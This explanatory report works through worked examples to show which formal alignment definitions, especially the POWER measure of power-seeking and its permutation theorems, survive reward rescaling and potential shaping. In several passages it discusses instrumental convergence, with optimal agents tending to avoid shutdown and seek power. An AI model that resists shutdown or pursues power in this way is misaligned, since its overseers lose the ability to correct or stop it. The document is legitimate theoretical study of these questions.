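# Which alignment definitions survive rescaling and shaping of the reward function

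## When two reward functions ask for the same behaviour

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent acts in an environment one step at a time and receives a number, the reward, at each step. A *reward function* is the rule that determines these rewards, and the agent's task is to maximise their total. Researchers in AI alignment, who study how to get AI systems to do what their designers intend, have used this framework to define exactly what it means for an agent to seek power, cause side effects, or lose value by optimising a slightly wrong goal. They have also proposed measures of how much two goals differ, and several definitions of *corrigibility*, the property of not resisting correction or shutdown.

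Most of these definitions take a reward function as input, but different reward functions can make the same behaviour optimal. Doubling every reward doesn't change the best course of action, and neither does adding the same amount to every step of a process that never ends. *Potential shaping* raises rewards in some places and lowers them in others without changing how any two courses of action compare. A definition can therefore give different numbers, and sometimes opposite verdicts, for two reward functions that make the same behaviour optimal. Finding out which definitions do this takes a little algebra.

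### Environments, policies and value

The standard model of an environment is the *Markov decision process*. It has a set of states, a set of actions, and probabilities (the *dynamics*) for where each action leads from each state. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. The model also has a distribution over starting states, a reward function R(s, a, s') for moving from state s to state s' by action a, and a *discount factor* γ between 0 and 1. A *policy* is a rule for choosing an action in each state, possibly at random.

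The *return* of a path through the environment is its discounted total reward:

G = R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …

With γ = 1/2, a reward two steps away counts a quarter as much as an immediate one. Discounting also keeps infinite sums finite, so a reward of r at every step forever adds up to r/(1 − γ).

This section mainly uses three averages of the return. V(s) is the expected return from state s under a given policy. Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in s and then following the policy. J is the policy's expected return averaged over the starting states, which gives its overall score. A star marks optimal behaviour, so V\*(s) is the highest expected return any policy can get from s. The *advantage*, Q(s, a) − V(s), measures how much better or worse an action is than the policy's average behaviour in that state.

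A five-state environment can show nearly everything that can go wrong. The agent starts at S and moves to D or H. From H it moves to A or B. Once it reaches D, A or B, it stays there forever. The discount factor γ is 1/2. The reward is 1 for each step spent in D, 3 for each step in A, and 0 for all other steps. Staying in D is therefore worth 1/(1 − 1/2) = 2, staying in A is worth 6, and staying in B is worth 0. The best move from H is to A, so V\*(H) = 1/2 × 6 = 3. From S, going to H and then A is worth 1.5, going to D is worth 1, and going to H and then B is worth 0.

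### Utilities have no natural zero and no natural unit

The freedom to rescale is older than reinforcement learning. In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave conditions under which a person's preferences among lotteries, meaning gambles with known probabilities, behave as though the person were maximising the expected value of some utility function. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) lists four such conditions:

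- *Completeness*: the person can compare any two lotteries.
- *Transitivity*: whoever prefers L₁ to L₂ and L₂ to L₃ also prefers L₁ to L₃.
- *Continuity*: if L₂ ranks between L₁ and L₃, some mixture of L₁ and L₃ is exactly as good as L₂.
- *Independence*: mixing two lotteries with the same third one, in the same proportion, does not change which of the two the person prefers.

The resulting utility function is unique "up to positive affine transformation". If u represents the preferences, then so does au + b for any positive a and any b, and no other function does. The function au + b works because its expected value is a times the expected value of u, plus b. No other function works because choosing utilities for a worst and a best outcome determines all the rest. By continuity, every outcome in between matches some gamble between those two, and the odds of that gamble fix the outcome's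 utility.

LessWrong's entry *utility function* illustrates the point with ice cream. Suppose that, for some person, the step from vanilla to chocolate is 60% as large as the step from no ice cream to vanilla. Utilities of 0, 5 and 8 for nothing, vanilla and chocolate fit that description, and so do 5, 15 and 21. Only the ratio between the steps affects the person's choices, so on either scale they are indifferent between vanilla for certain and a 62.5% chance of chocolate and otherwise nothing.

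Temperature works the same way, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out. Temperatures of 20 and 10 degrees Celsius are 68 and 50 degrees Fahrenheit, so whether the first is "twice as hot" as the second depends on the scale. The first is hotter on either scale.

In a Markov decision process, the return serves as utility and a policy is a lottery over paths, so a positive affine change to the return cannot alter which policy is best. A reward function divides the return among individual steps, and the same total can be divided in many ways.

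### Potential shaping

Designers often add extra rewards to guide a learning agent towards a distant goal. This is called *reward shaping*, and it can backfire. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) gives a toy example of a bicycle on a short road. Each move gives a reward of −1, reaching the goal gives 100, and there is no discounting. The designer adds 3 for every move in the right direction. A move forward now gives 2 and a move back gives −1, so each round trip gains 1, and repeating it for ever earns more than reaching the goal. This happened in practice. Randløv and Alstrøm reported in 1998 that an agent they had rewarded for driving towards a goal, but not punished for driving away, rode in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius around its starting point.

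The fix is to give each position on the road a potential and add the change in potential to the agent's reward. If the four positions have potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9, a step forward adds 3 and a step back subtracts 3. These cancel over a round trip, so its total reward is still −2, as it was before shaping.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this into a theorem. Let Φ be any function of the state, called the *potential*. Potential shaping replaces the reward R with

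R'(s, a, s') = R(s, a, s') + γΦ(s') − Φ(s).

The discount factor multiplies the potential of the new state because the agent arrives there one step later. Ng and his co-authors proved that this change preserves the optimal policies for any Φ. According to the course notes *Reward Shaping* (2025), Porteus established a similar result in 1975.

The proof is a telescoping sum. Add up the extra rewards along a path of T steps. Each state in the middle of the path contributes its potential twice, once as a place of arrival and once as a place of departure, with opposite signs. As *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (2026) writes it out, only the ends are left:

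Σ γᵗ[γΦ(sₜ₊₁) − Φ(sₜ)] = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀), summing from t = 0 to T − 1.

If the process never ends, γᵀ shrinks to zero and the first term disappears. (In that paper's own setting, where episodes stop after 324 steps and γ is 0.99, what remains of it is under 4% of the largest potential.) Every path that starts at s₀ therefore has its return changed by the same amount, −Φ(s₀), wherever it goes afterwards. Taking averages gives the identities that matter:

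Q'(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s)

V'(s) = V(s) − Φ(s)

J' = J − E[Φ(s₀)]

They hold for every policy, optimal or not. All actions in a given state lose the same amount, so the best action and the advantages do not change. Every policy's score also falls by the same amount, so the ranking of all policies, including suboptimal ones, is unchanged.

Klassen derives the identity for optimal behaviour differently, using the fact that Q\* is the only solution of the Bellman equation. In that equation, the value of an action equals the expected immediate reward plus γ times the value of the best action in the next state. Subtracting Φ(s) from both sides and rearranging gives the Bellman equation of the shaped process, with Q\*(s, a) − Φ(s) in place of the unknown. This equation also has only one solution, so Q\*(s, a) − Φ(s) must be the optimal action-value function of the shaped process.

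If the potential is Φ(s) = V\*(s), shaping makes the optimal value of every state zero, although the agent faces the same choices and should make them in the same way. Any attempt to infer something about an agent from the optimal values of states has to account for this.

For the five-state environment, a milder potential is enough, with Φ(A) = Φ(B) = 1 and Φ = 0 in every other state. This adds 1/2 × 1 − 0 = 1/2 to the reward for moving from H to A or B, and 1/2 × 1 − 1 = −1/2 to the reward for staying in A or B. All other rewards stay the same.

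| State | Reward before | Added | Reward after | V\* before | V\* after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| H | 0 | +0.5 | 0.5 | 3 | 3 |
| D | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| A | 3 | −0.5 | 2.5 | 6 | 5 |
| B | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | −1 |

The three courses still score 1.5, 1 and 0, because the half point gained at H exactly offsets the half points lost at every later step. Shaping usually makes the reward depend on where the agent goes next. Here the reward still depends only on the current state, because the two states that follow H have equal potentials, and so do the two that follow S. Some definitions in the alignment literature allow only rewards of that kind, and an objection that used a reward they exclude would be unfair.

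A cycle can earn nonzero shaping reward, as *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes, although people sometimes state the theorem as "a cycle earns no shaping reward". An agent that stays in A collects −0.5 at every step. If A's potential were −1, the agent would collect +0.5 at every step, which looks like an incentive to idle. For either potential, the discounted sum of shaping rewards is the same for every policy that starts from A, so no policy can gain an advantage over another by repeating the cycle.

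### What the theorem leaves out

Ng and his co-authors also proved a converse: without further assumptions about the environment, any other addition to the reward may make a bad policy optimal. In *Calculus on MDPs* (2022), Jenner and colleagues restated this result by saying that potential shaping is the only *additive* change that preserves the set of optimal policies under arbitrary dynamics. They also showed that this holds even when the designer has certain kinds of partial knowledge of the dynamics.

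The converse covers only a fixed term added to the reward, so it does not apply to positive rescaling, which is safe in every environment but does not add a fixed term. It also does not cover every pair of reward functions that rank policies the same way. Suppose one action in one state gives a reward of 1 if it leads to state X and 0.1 if it leads to state Y, and everything else in the environment gives no reward. A second reward function swaps the 1 and the 0.1. In any given environment, the action's expected rewards under the two functions are either both positive or both zero, so one function is effectively a positive multiple of the other, and they rank all policies alike. But the multiple varies with the environment, and no combination of shaping and a single rescaling turns one function into the other.

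A constant shift, on the other hand, needs no separate theorem as long as the process never ends. Take the same potential everywhere, Φ = −c/(1 − γ). Then

γΦ − Φ = −(1 − γ)Φ = c,

so this shaping adds exactly c to every step. With γ = 1/2 and c = 1 the potential is −2, and every value in the five-state environment rises by 2. In tasks that can end, the potential has to be zero at the end state, and the equivalence breaks down.

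The theorem also covers only which policies are best, and a learner may take a long time to find them. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026), which gets its potentials from a language model, states that a bad potential can slow learning without bound by steering exploration away from the useful parts of the environment. "The same behaviour" therefore means the same ranking of policies, and two agents trained for a week on equivalent rewards may well behave differently at the end of it.

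### How large the family of equivalent rewards is

Other changes to a reward function, besides shaping and rescaling, can also leave the optimal behaviour unchanged. To map all of them, *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) considers the objects that can be computed from a reward function, such as its Q-values, its optimal policies or the returns of its paths. For each object, two reward functions belong to the same group if the computation gives the same result for both. These groups form the object's *invariance partition*. The coarser the partition, the more information about the reward function the computation discards.

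If one quantity can be computed from another, it has all of the other's invariances. Skalse and colleagues show that shaping does not change the advantage function, so any definition that uses only advantages is also unaffected by shaping. Shaping does change Q-values, by Φ(s), so a definition that uses them has to cancel that change to be unaffected by shaping. Rescaling changes both advantages and Q-values.

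Another transformation is possible when actions have uncertain results. Suppose an action leads to either of two states with equal probability. A reward of 4 for one state and 0 for the other has the same average as a reward of 2 for each, or 10 for one and −6 for the other. Skalse and his co-authors call such a change *S'-redistribution*, after the usual symbol for the next state, because it moves reward between possible next states while keeping the expected reward of each state and action fixed. It also permits any change to the reward for a transition that cannot happen. If rewards depend only on the current state and action, there is nothing to redistribute.

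*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proves that two reward functions rank all policies the same way in a given environment if and only if some combination of positive rescaling, potential shaping and S'-redistribution turns one into the other. Such reward functions are called *equivalent*. Together with the identities above, the theorem implies that the scores of policies under two equivalent rewards satisfy J' = aJ + b for some constants a > 0 and b. This is the same freedom that von Neumann and Morgenstern found in utility functions, applied here to policy scores.

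A weaker relation asks only that the two reward functions have the same *optimal* policies, and it holds for many more pairs. In the five-state environment, raise the reward at B from 0 to 2.5. Staying in B is now worth 5, and the course H then B scores 1.25. The best course is still H then A, at 1.5, and A is still the better move from H. But H then B used to rank below D and now ranks above it. Skalse and colleagues describe the whole class of changes that keep the optimal policies. Choose any new value function Ψ, and adjust the rewards so that

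E[R'(s, a, s') + γΨ(s')] ≤ Ψ(s),

with equality exactly when a was an optimal action before. The optimal actions then attain the new values and all others fall short, by as much or as little as one likes.

Equivalence in the strict sense is a reasonable test for alignment definitions, because several of them concern how bad a mistaken policy is, which the wider class does not determine. Skalse and his co-authors also suggest that preserving the whole ranking may be prudent, because real learning algorithms are not guaranteed to find an optimal policy. The strict sense is also the more lenient test, since it includes fewer changes to the reward function, so a definition that fails it would fail the wider one too.

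The link to utility theory can be made exact. Skalse and colleagues prove that preferences among lotteries over *paths* fix the reward function up to positive rescaling, arbitrary changes to transitions the agent can never reach, and shaping whose potential has the same value k at all initial states. The main step of the proof considers a new reward function that lowers the return of every complete path by k. Once the agent has reached a state s by a particular route, the rewards before s are fixed under both functions, so the new function must lower the return from s onwards by an amount Φ(s) that cannot depend on what the agent does next. Since the return from s is the next reward plus γ times the return from s', the new reward has to be R + γΦ(s') − Φ(s), which is shaping. At an initial state there are no earlier rewards, so Φ equals k.

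The condition on initial states matters because shaping can change the order of paths that start in different states. If an environment can start in either of two states, with potentials 0 and 5, shaping subtracts 5 from the return of every path from the second state, so those paths may drop below paths from the first. The ranking of policies stays the same, because a policy has no effect on the starting state. The five-state environment has only one starting state, whose standard potential is 0, so shaping does not change the returns of complete paths.

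### Testing a definition

We can test any formal definition of alignment by applying it to two equivalent reward functions and checking whether the number it returns, or the verdict drawn from that number, changes. If the definition handles several reward functions at once, we can also check whether either result changes under *common* rescaling, which multiplies all the functions by the same factor, and under *separate* rescaling, which multiplies each by its own.

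Shaping can change the difference in optimal value between two states, and even reverse its sign, so this difference is an unreliable measure of how much better off an agent is in one state than in another. For A and D, the difference is 6 − 2 = 4 before shaping and 5 − 2 = 3 after it. A still comes out ahead, but only because the potential is small. If the potential at A and B were 5 instead of 1, the optimal value of A would fall to 1 and D would come out ahead. Shaping cannot change the difference between going to H and going to D from the start, 1.5 − 1 = 0.5, because both actions begin at S and lose the same Φ(S). Doubling the rewards doubles this difference but keeps it positive.

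Rescaling reward functions separately can change which option has the higher average. Suppose a second reward function gives a reward of 1 for each step in D and 0 elsewhere, so that going to D is worth 1 and going to H is worth 0. Averaged over the two reward functions, D is worth 1 and H is worth 0.75, so D wins. If both reward functions are multiplied by 3, the averages become 3 for D and 2.25 for H, and D still wins. If only the original is multiplied by 3, the averages become 2 for D and 2.25 for H, so H wins, even though the best behaviour under each reward function is unchanged.

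Such failures are worth taking seriously because equivalent rewards are, within their environment, the same goal written in different ways. Skalse and colleagues observe that watching an expert cannot distinguish between two reward functions that produce the same expert behaviour. Even knowing how the agent ranks every possible policy would not distinguish between equivalent rewards. If one counts as power-seeking under a definition and the other does not, the difference comes only from how the goal is written, just as whether one day is "twice as hot" as another depends on the temperature scale.

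Some designers will object that they meant the numbers in their reward functions literally. If a firm rewards two agents in dollars of profit, their reward functions share a unit, and multiplying only one of them by 3 would misstate that agent's profit. Philosophers disagree about utility in a related way. On what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls psychological realism, a utility function corresponds to something real, such as strength of desire. Others hold that it is merely a convenient way to represent preferences. Some realists also accept evidence about utility from outside a person's choices, such as introspection, and for them two functions that fit the same choices need not be equally correct.

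Designers may also intend a reward function for environments that do not exist yet, and in that case a theorem supports the objection. Skalse and colleagues show that S'-redistribution is safe only in the environment it was worked out for. Wherever the dynamics of a new environment differ from the old, a reward function that was equivalent in the old one can have any expected rewards in the new. Rescaling and shaping are much safer in new environments because they preserve the ranking under all dynamics, but shaping still depends on its discount factor. If the shaped rewards in the table, built for γ = 1/2, are used with γ = 0.9, the half point gained at H no longer offsets the losses that follow. Either course through H then ends up 3.6 lower than without shaping, while the course to D is unaffected, which is enough to reverse a close choice.

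This objection succeeds against S'-redistribution whenever the reward function has to work in more than one environment, and against separate rescaling whenever there is a shared unit. It is much weaker against common rescaling, since hardly anyone would want an agent to count as power-seeking when its reward is measured in cents and harmless when it is measured in dollars. Where the objection succeeds, the definition depends on something that cannot be inferred from behaviour in the given environment, such as a unit, a zero point or a set of future environments. Whoever applies the definition has to supply that information and defend the choice.

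## Power measured as average attainable value

POWER is a well-known definition that averages over many reward functions and needs them to share a unit. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) introduced it in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* to study *instrumental convergence*, the idea that agents with very different final goals will pursue some of the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on or gathering resources. Their definition starts from the view, held by some philosophers, that power is the ability to achieve a range of goals. On this view, an agent is in a better position when it can do well under more reward functions.

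### The definition

Turner and colleagues begin with a probability distribution over reward functions, which may represent uncertainty about an agent's goal or simply a range of possible goals. The POWER of a state s is then

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) E[V\*(s) − R(s)].

E averages over the reward functions in the distribution, each of which has its own V\*. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for being in s now, because the agent is already there and cannot control it. The remaining rewards start one step later, so they carry an extra factor of γ, which the formula divides out. Multiplying by 1 − γ turns the discounted total into an average per step and stops it from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. For example, if every state gives a reward of r, POWER equals r.

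POWER is the best average reward the agent can get for each goal from the next step onwards, averaged over goals. An action counts as seeking more POWER than another if the states it leads to have, on average, at least as much POWER. The definition allows only rewards that depend on the current state, and their distribution must be bounded.

In the five-state environment, suppose each state's reward is drawn independently from the uniform distribution on [0, 1]. With γ = 1/2, the factor in front is 1. An agent in D can only stay there, so V\*(D) − R(D) = 2R(D) − R(D) = R(D), which averages 1/2. An agent in H can move to whichever of A and B has the higher reward, so V\*(H) − R(H) is the larger of R(A) and R(B), which averages 2/3. H has more POWER than D because it leaves the agent a choice.

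### How often an action is optimal

Turner and colleagues also define the *optimality probability* of an action, which is the probability that the action is optimal under a reward function drawn from the distribution. It depends only on which choice is best, not on how much the agent gains by choosing well.

Both choices at S share the reward at S, so it can be left out of the comparison. Going to D is then worth R(D), and going to H is worth the average of R(H) and the larger of R(A) and R(B). The expected value of that average is (1/2 + 2/3)/2 = 7/12. R(D) is uniform on [0, 1], and the value of going to H is independent of it and lies in the same range, so the probability that R(D) is smaller equals the expected value of going to H. Going to H is therefore optimal with probability 7/12, and going to D with probability 5/12.

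Optimality probability passes every test in this report's first section, because it depends on a reward function only through its optimal policies. Rescaling each sampled reward function by its own factor, or shaping it with its own potential, leaves the probability at 7/12. The same changes can alter POWER, because it depends on the size of V\*.

### Shaping reverses the ranking

Applying the standard potential to every sampled reward function adds 1/2 to the reward at H and subtracts 1/2 at A and B. The definition still covers the new rewards because they depend only on the current state. An agent in H can now get the larger of R(A) and R(B), minus 1/2. The POWER of H therefore falls from 2/3 to 1/6, while the POWER of D stays at 1/2. D now has more POWER than H, although every sampled reward function keeps the same optimal policies.

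The same thing happens in general. Shaping lowers V\*(s) by Φ(s) and changes R(s) by γΦ(next) − Φ(s), where Φ(next) is the expected potential of the state that follows s. (This has to be the same for every action in s, or the shaped reward would depend on the action.) Subtracting one from the other leaves

POWER'(s) = POWER(s) − (1 − γ)Φ(next).

A designer who is free to choose the potential can therefore lower or raise the POWER of H by any amount. Requiring rewards to lie between 0 and 1 doesn't solve the problem. The shaped rewards range from −1/2 to 3/2, so halving them and adding 1/4 puts them between 0 and 1. POWER is then 1/2 at D and 1/3 at H, so D still has higher POWER than H.

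The subtracted R(s) causes the problem. Shaping adds half a point to the reward at H and subtracts it over the later steps. POWER leaves out the added half point, because it belongs to the current state, but includes the later deductions. Without the subtraction of R(s), the average optimal value is 1 at D and 1/2 + 2/3 = 7/6 at H, and the standard potential changes neither number. As long as rewards depend only on the current state, shaping preserves the difference in average optimal value between the next states of any two actions available in the same state. Those next states must have equal expected potentials, so shaping lowers both averages equally. Turner and colleagues considered average optimal value and rejected it, partly because it credits the agent for its initial presence in a state. Subtracting R(s) is a sensible correction for measuring control, but it loses invariance under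 shaping.

Turner and colleagues give uncertainty about the exact form of reward shaping as a reason for using a distribution of goals. This weakens the objection that the example is artificial because nobody shapes a whole distribution. Someone who knows what an agent should do, but not how its designers shaped the reward, would have to determine the shaping before ranking D and H by POWER.

The problem is smaller for farsighted agents. For a fixed potential, the correction (1 − γ)Φ(next) vanishes as γ approaches 1, and at γ = 1, where POWER depends on long-run average reward, a bounded potential has no effect. For γ below 1, a large enough potential can still reverse a ranking. With γ = 0.99, the ranking of D and H reverses once the potential at A and B exceeds about 16.7. A designer could plausibly choose a potential that large, since designers often want potentials that resemble values,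 and the values of those states can reach 100.

### Whose unit counts

Multiplying every sampled reward function by the same positive number multiplies every state's POWER by that number, so the ranking of states stays the same. Adding a constant c to the reward at every step adds c to every state's POWER. Turner (2022) gives an extreme case of this shift in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*. In any environment, a reward of 1 everywhere gives every state a POWER of 1, and a reward of 0 everywhere gives every state a POWER of 0, although an agent has no reason to prefer one policy over another under either reward.

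| Change to every sampled reward function | POWER of D | POWER of H | Probability that going to H is optimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/2 | 2/3 | 7/12 |
| Multiply by 10 | 5 | 20/3 | 7/12 |
| Add 1 to every step | 3/2 | 5/3 | 7/12 |
| Apply the standard potential | 1/2 | 1/6 | 7/12 |

Rescaling reward functions by different factors can change which states have more POWER. Suppose there are only two possible reward functions, each with probability 1/2. One pays 1 for each step in D and nothing elsewhere, and the other pays 1 for each step in A and nothing elsewhere. POWER is 1/2 at both D and H. If the reward function that favours D is multiplied by 10, POWER becomes 5 at D and stays at 1/2 at H. If the other one is multiplied by 10 instead, POWER is 1/2 at D and 5 at H. In both cases, each reward function keeps the same optimal policies, so going to H is still optimal with probability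 1/2.

Turner proves in the thesis that when one distribution is a mixture of two others, its POWER is the same mixture of theirs. Multiplying one reward function in the distribution by k therefore multiplies its contribution to the average by k, as a larger weight would. In the example, multiplying the D-favouring reward by 10 has the same effect on the comparison as raising its probability from 1/2 to 10/11. A reader who knows only that D has ten times the POWER of H cannot tell whether the D-favouring goal is likely or just has large rewards.

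Economists and philosophers call this difficulty the problem of *interpersonal comparisons of utility*. Each person's utility has an arbitrary unit, so a sum of several people's utilities has no meaning until someone decides how the units compare. In POWER, each reward function corresponds to a person. Adding a different constant to each reward function raises the POWER of every state by the average of the constants, so the ranking of states stays the same. Similarly, a utilitarian comparing two policies for the same people needs to compare their units of utility but not their zero points.

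Drawing every reward from [0, 1] sets the unit by convention, which is reasonable when nothing is known about the goals. Dividing each reward function by the gap between its highest and lowest rewards would remove the factor of 10 from the example. But shaping changes that gap, so it would also change how much weight each function gets in the average. Dividing by the standard deviation would generally give different averages again. Anyone who wants a ranking from POWER has to justify one of these choices.

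### The permutation theorems

Turner and colleagues point out that POWER depends on the reward distribution. A distribution concentrated on a reward for being shut down gives the shutdown state the most POWER. Their theorems therefore concern "most" distributions, in a technical sense that requires some definitions.

Permuting the states in a distribution over reward functions gives another distribution. For instance, state A might get the rewards that state D used to get, and D those of A. The distributions produced by all possible permutations form the *orbit* of the original. A state s has at least as much POWER as s' for *most* distributions if, in every orbit, at least as many distributions give s strictly more POWER than s' as give it strictly less.

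Every policy determines how often the agent will visit each state, with later visits discounted. In the five-state environment, an agent that starts at H and goes to A makes one visit to H and a discounted total of one visit to A, while an agent at D makes a discounted total of two visits to D. Turner and colleagues ignore *dominated* patterns of visits, which are never the unique best under any reward function. They prove that if swapping some pairs of states turns all the non-dominated patterns available from s' into patterns available from s, then s has at least as much POWER as s' for most bounded distributions, at every discount factor. If s also has a non-dominated pattern that the swap doesn't produce, the same statement with s and s' exchanged is false.

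The proof swaps the states to pair each distribution that gives s' more POWER than s with one that gives s more POWER than s'. No two distributions are paired with the same one, so the distributions that favour s' can never outnumber those that favour s.

A similar theorem covers optimality probability and holds for all distributions, bounded or not, but it also requires that the agent can reach the states behind the two actions only by taking those actions. These symmetries are hard to satisfy exactly, so Turner and colleagues also prove versions for agents that maximise average reward, the case γ = 1. For these agents, only the ends matter, meaning the places or cycles where the agent can end up. Suppose the ends available through one choice contain a copy of those available through another, and the two sets do not overlap with each other or with any other non-dominated ends. Then, for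 most distributions, the first set is at least as likely to contain the optimal end. A shut-down agent has only one end, so average-optimal agents tend to avoid shutdown when they have several others. In Pac-Man, for example, they tend not to walk straight into a ghost, even though most of the reward functions have nothing to do with the game's score.

These results assume that the environment is finite, that the agent observes it fully and acts optimally, and that rewards depend on states. Turner and colleagues add that irregular randomness in the environment can make the symmetry conditions hard to meet.

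In the five-state environment with γ = 1/2, the condition for all discount factors fails. An agent that starts at D makes two discounted visits to D, but no policy starting from H makes two discounted visits to any single state, because the agent spends its first step in H. The average-reward version of the condition holds, because swapping D and A maps the only end state reachable from D to one of the two reachable from H. The result still holds here for every discount factor, because the POWER of D is always the mean of R(D) and the POWER of H is always the mean of the larger of R(A) and R(B).

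### What the theorems still license

The theorem for POWER covers every bounded distribution, including shaped ones, so it remains true after shaping. However, shaping changes the orbit that the theorem refers to.

With independent uniform rewards, permuting the states leaves the distribution unchanged. The orbit therefore has one member, and the theorem ranks the states for the distribution itself, with H ahead. Shaping with the standard potential breaks this symmetry, because it adds 1/2 at H, subtracts 1/2 at A and B, and leaves S and D unchanged. These adjustments can be assigned to the five states in 30 ways, so the shaped distribution's orbit has 30 members. Computing POWER for each member puts H ahead in 22 and D ahead in 8. The theorem still holds, but D is ahead in the shaped distribution we started with, which is the only one of the 30 guaranteed to represent the original goals.

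Permuting and shaping do not commute. If one swaps D and A and then shapes, D gets A's original reward. If one shapes first, D gets that reward minus 1/2. The resulting reward function is no longer a shaped version of the swapped goal, and different behaviour may be optimal under it. Equivalent reward functions can therefore have orbits that contain quite different goals.

The theorem shows that, however the designers wrote the goals, at least as many permutations of the written rewards favour H as favour D. It does not show that H has more POWER for the distribution at hand, unless that distribution is symmetric as written. It also does not give a fixed share of goals that make H more powerful, since that share was 1 before shaping and 22/30 after it.

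Rescaling the reward functions separately leads to the same conclusion. Multiplying the D-favouring one by 10 gives a pair whose orbit has 20 members. H has more POWER in 12 of them, D has more in 6, including the rescaled pair itself, and they tie in 2.

### More power, less often optimal

Turner shows in the thesis that an action can lead to more POWER and still be less likely to be optimal. In one small environment with independent uniform rewards and γ = 1, an agent can go north, to a state with a POWER of 3/4, or north-east, to one with a POWER of 2/3. Going north is optimal with probability 1/3 and going north-east with probability 2/3. Every end worth choosing after the north-east move is also available after the north move, but for most reward functions going north is a detour.

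The gap can be even larger for a short-sighted agent. In another of Turner's examples, going right leads to more POWER than going up at every positive discount factor. Yet with γ = 0.12 and independent rewards that tend to be high, going up is optimal with a probability of about 0.91.

POWER and optimal choice can also diverge in the five-state environment, even when they are compared across permutations of the rewards. The rewards −10, 0, 1, 1 and 1 can be assigned to the five states in 20 distinct ways. With γ = 1/2, H has more POWER than D in 8 of them, D has more in 2, and they tie in 10. But going to D from S is the only optimal choice in 9, going to H is the only one in 7, and both are optimal in 4. The agent often avoids H because H's own reward is low, and POWER leaves out that reward.

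Turner and colleagues explain the difference by comparing POWER to a mean and optimality probability to a median. A few goals that gain a great deal from a state can give it high POWER even if most goals would send the agent elsewhere. Only POWER needs a common unit, because it depends on how the sizes of gains compare across goals. Turner believes that seeking POWER is often more likely to be optimal, but proves that the structure of the environment alone cannot determine when it is.

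### Power without utilities

Some measures of power never use a reward function, so no change to the rewards can affect them. One is *empowerment*, which measures how much information an agent's actions carry about what it will observe n steps later. In a deterministic environment, it is the logarithm of the number of observations the agent can bring about. For n = 1, it is 0 bits at D and 1 bit at H. Turner and colleagues object that the choice of n is arbitrary and that empowerment ignores how much the agent cares about the future. They give an environment in which empowerment differs between odd and even n however large n gets, and two others in which it is equal at states that offer clearly different amounts of control.

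Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, takes a related approach. Tarsney's agents move through a finite decision tree, with choices and chance events, until they reach one of at least three final outcomes. At each point in the tree, the agent has a set of available lotteries over these outcomes, including those it can get by randomising. To have more power is to have a larger set, and Tarsney makes "larger" precise in four ways:

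- *Inclusion*: the larger set contains the smaller one.
- *Interiority*: the smaller set lies strictly inside the larger one, touching none of its boundary.
- *Permuted inclusion*: the larger set contains a copy of the smaller one with the outcomes relabelled.
- *Permuted interiority*: such a copy lies strictly inside the larger set.

Tarsney connects power with behaviour by considering an agent with a random utility function. The distribution must treat all outcomes alike, rule out no region of possible utilities between 0 and 1, and give probability zero to complete indifference. Such an agent is more likely than not to choose a strictly larger set under inclusion or permuted interiority, and almost certain to choose it under interiority. Under permuted inclusion, the larger set is only guaranteed to be at least as likely a choice as the smaller one.

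The five-state environment, written as a decision tree, has three final outcomes: D, A and B. An agent that goes to D gets D for certain, while an agent that goes to H can choose any lottery over A and B. Neither set of available lotteries contains the other, but relabelling D as A places the single lottery at D inside the set at H, so H has more power under permuted inclusion. The two definitions based on interiors don't apply, because a set of lotteries that all give D zero probability has no interior. A random agent with no ties in its utilities goes to H with probability 2/3, since each of the three outcomes is equally likely to be its favourite.

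All four relations pass the tests in full. They use no utilities, so neither common nor separate rescaling can affect them, and only final outcomes have utilities, so there are no step-by-step rewards for shaping to change. Separate rescaling can, however, change the description of a random agent. For example, halving every utility function that ranks D highest makes the distribution no longer symmetric across outcomes. But no agent changes its choice, so Tarsney's conclusions also hold for any distribution that separate rescaling can turn into one of the required kind.

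The drawback is that many situations have no ranking. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of decision trees can guarantee that random agents are at least as likely to choose the higher-ranked of two trees as the lower-ranked one. With three outcomes, the proof compares a choice X, which lets the agent rule out one outcome and leaves the other two equally likely, with a choice Y, which lets it give one outcome a probability of 3/5 and leaves the others at 1/5 each. An agent that values two outcomes at 1 and the third at 0 expects 1 from X and 4/5 from Y. An agent that values one outcome at 1 and the other two at 0 expects 1/2 from X and 3/5 from Y. Which choice is more common therefore depends on which kind of agent is more common. Rescaling cannot turn one kind into the other, so this gap in the ranking does not come from the choice of units.

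An invariant measure can still rank every pair of states. Tarsney mentions a candidate that uses no utilities. It finds the highest probability the agent can give each set of outcomes, then averages those probabilities over all the sets. In the five-state tree, this gives 1/2 at D and 3/4 at H. Rescaling the rewards does not change this measure, but by the theorem it cannot reliably predict what random agents choose. POWER also ranks every pair of states, but only after someone has fixed the distribution and the units.

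### Do the theorems predict anything?

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) accepts the mathematics of the permutation theorems but argues that they do little to support fears of an AI catastrophe. Those fears are justified only if many intelligent agents would pursue power far enough to permanently disempower humanity. Thorstad observes that most people want money, but few would rob a bank even if they could get away with it, because they have other values too.

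The objection most relevant to permutations is that they are "motivationally inert". An agent acts on its own values, so the fact that it would act differently with permuted values is little evidence of what it will do. Thorstad gives the example of a person who values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers would make the person a robber, but this does not mean the person could easily have become one. Adding blackmail and murder to the options creates more permutations that favour crime without making crime more likely.

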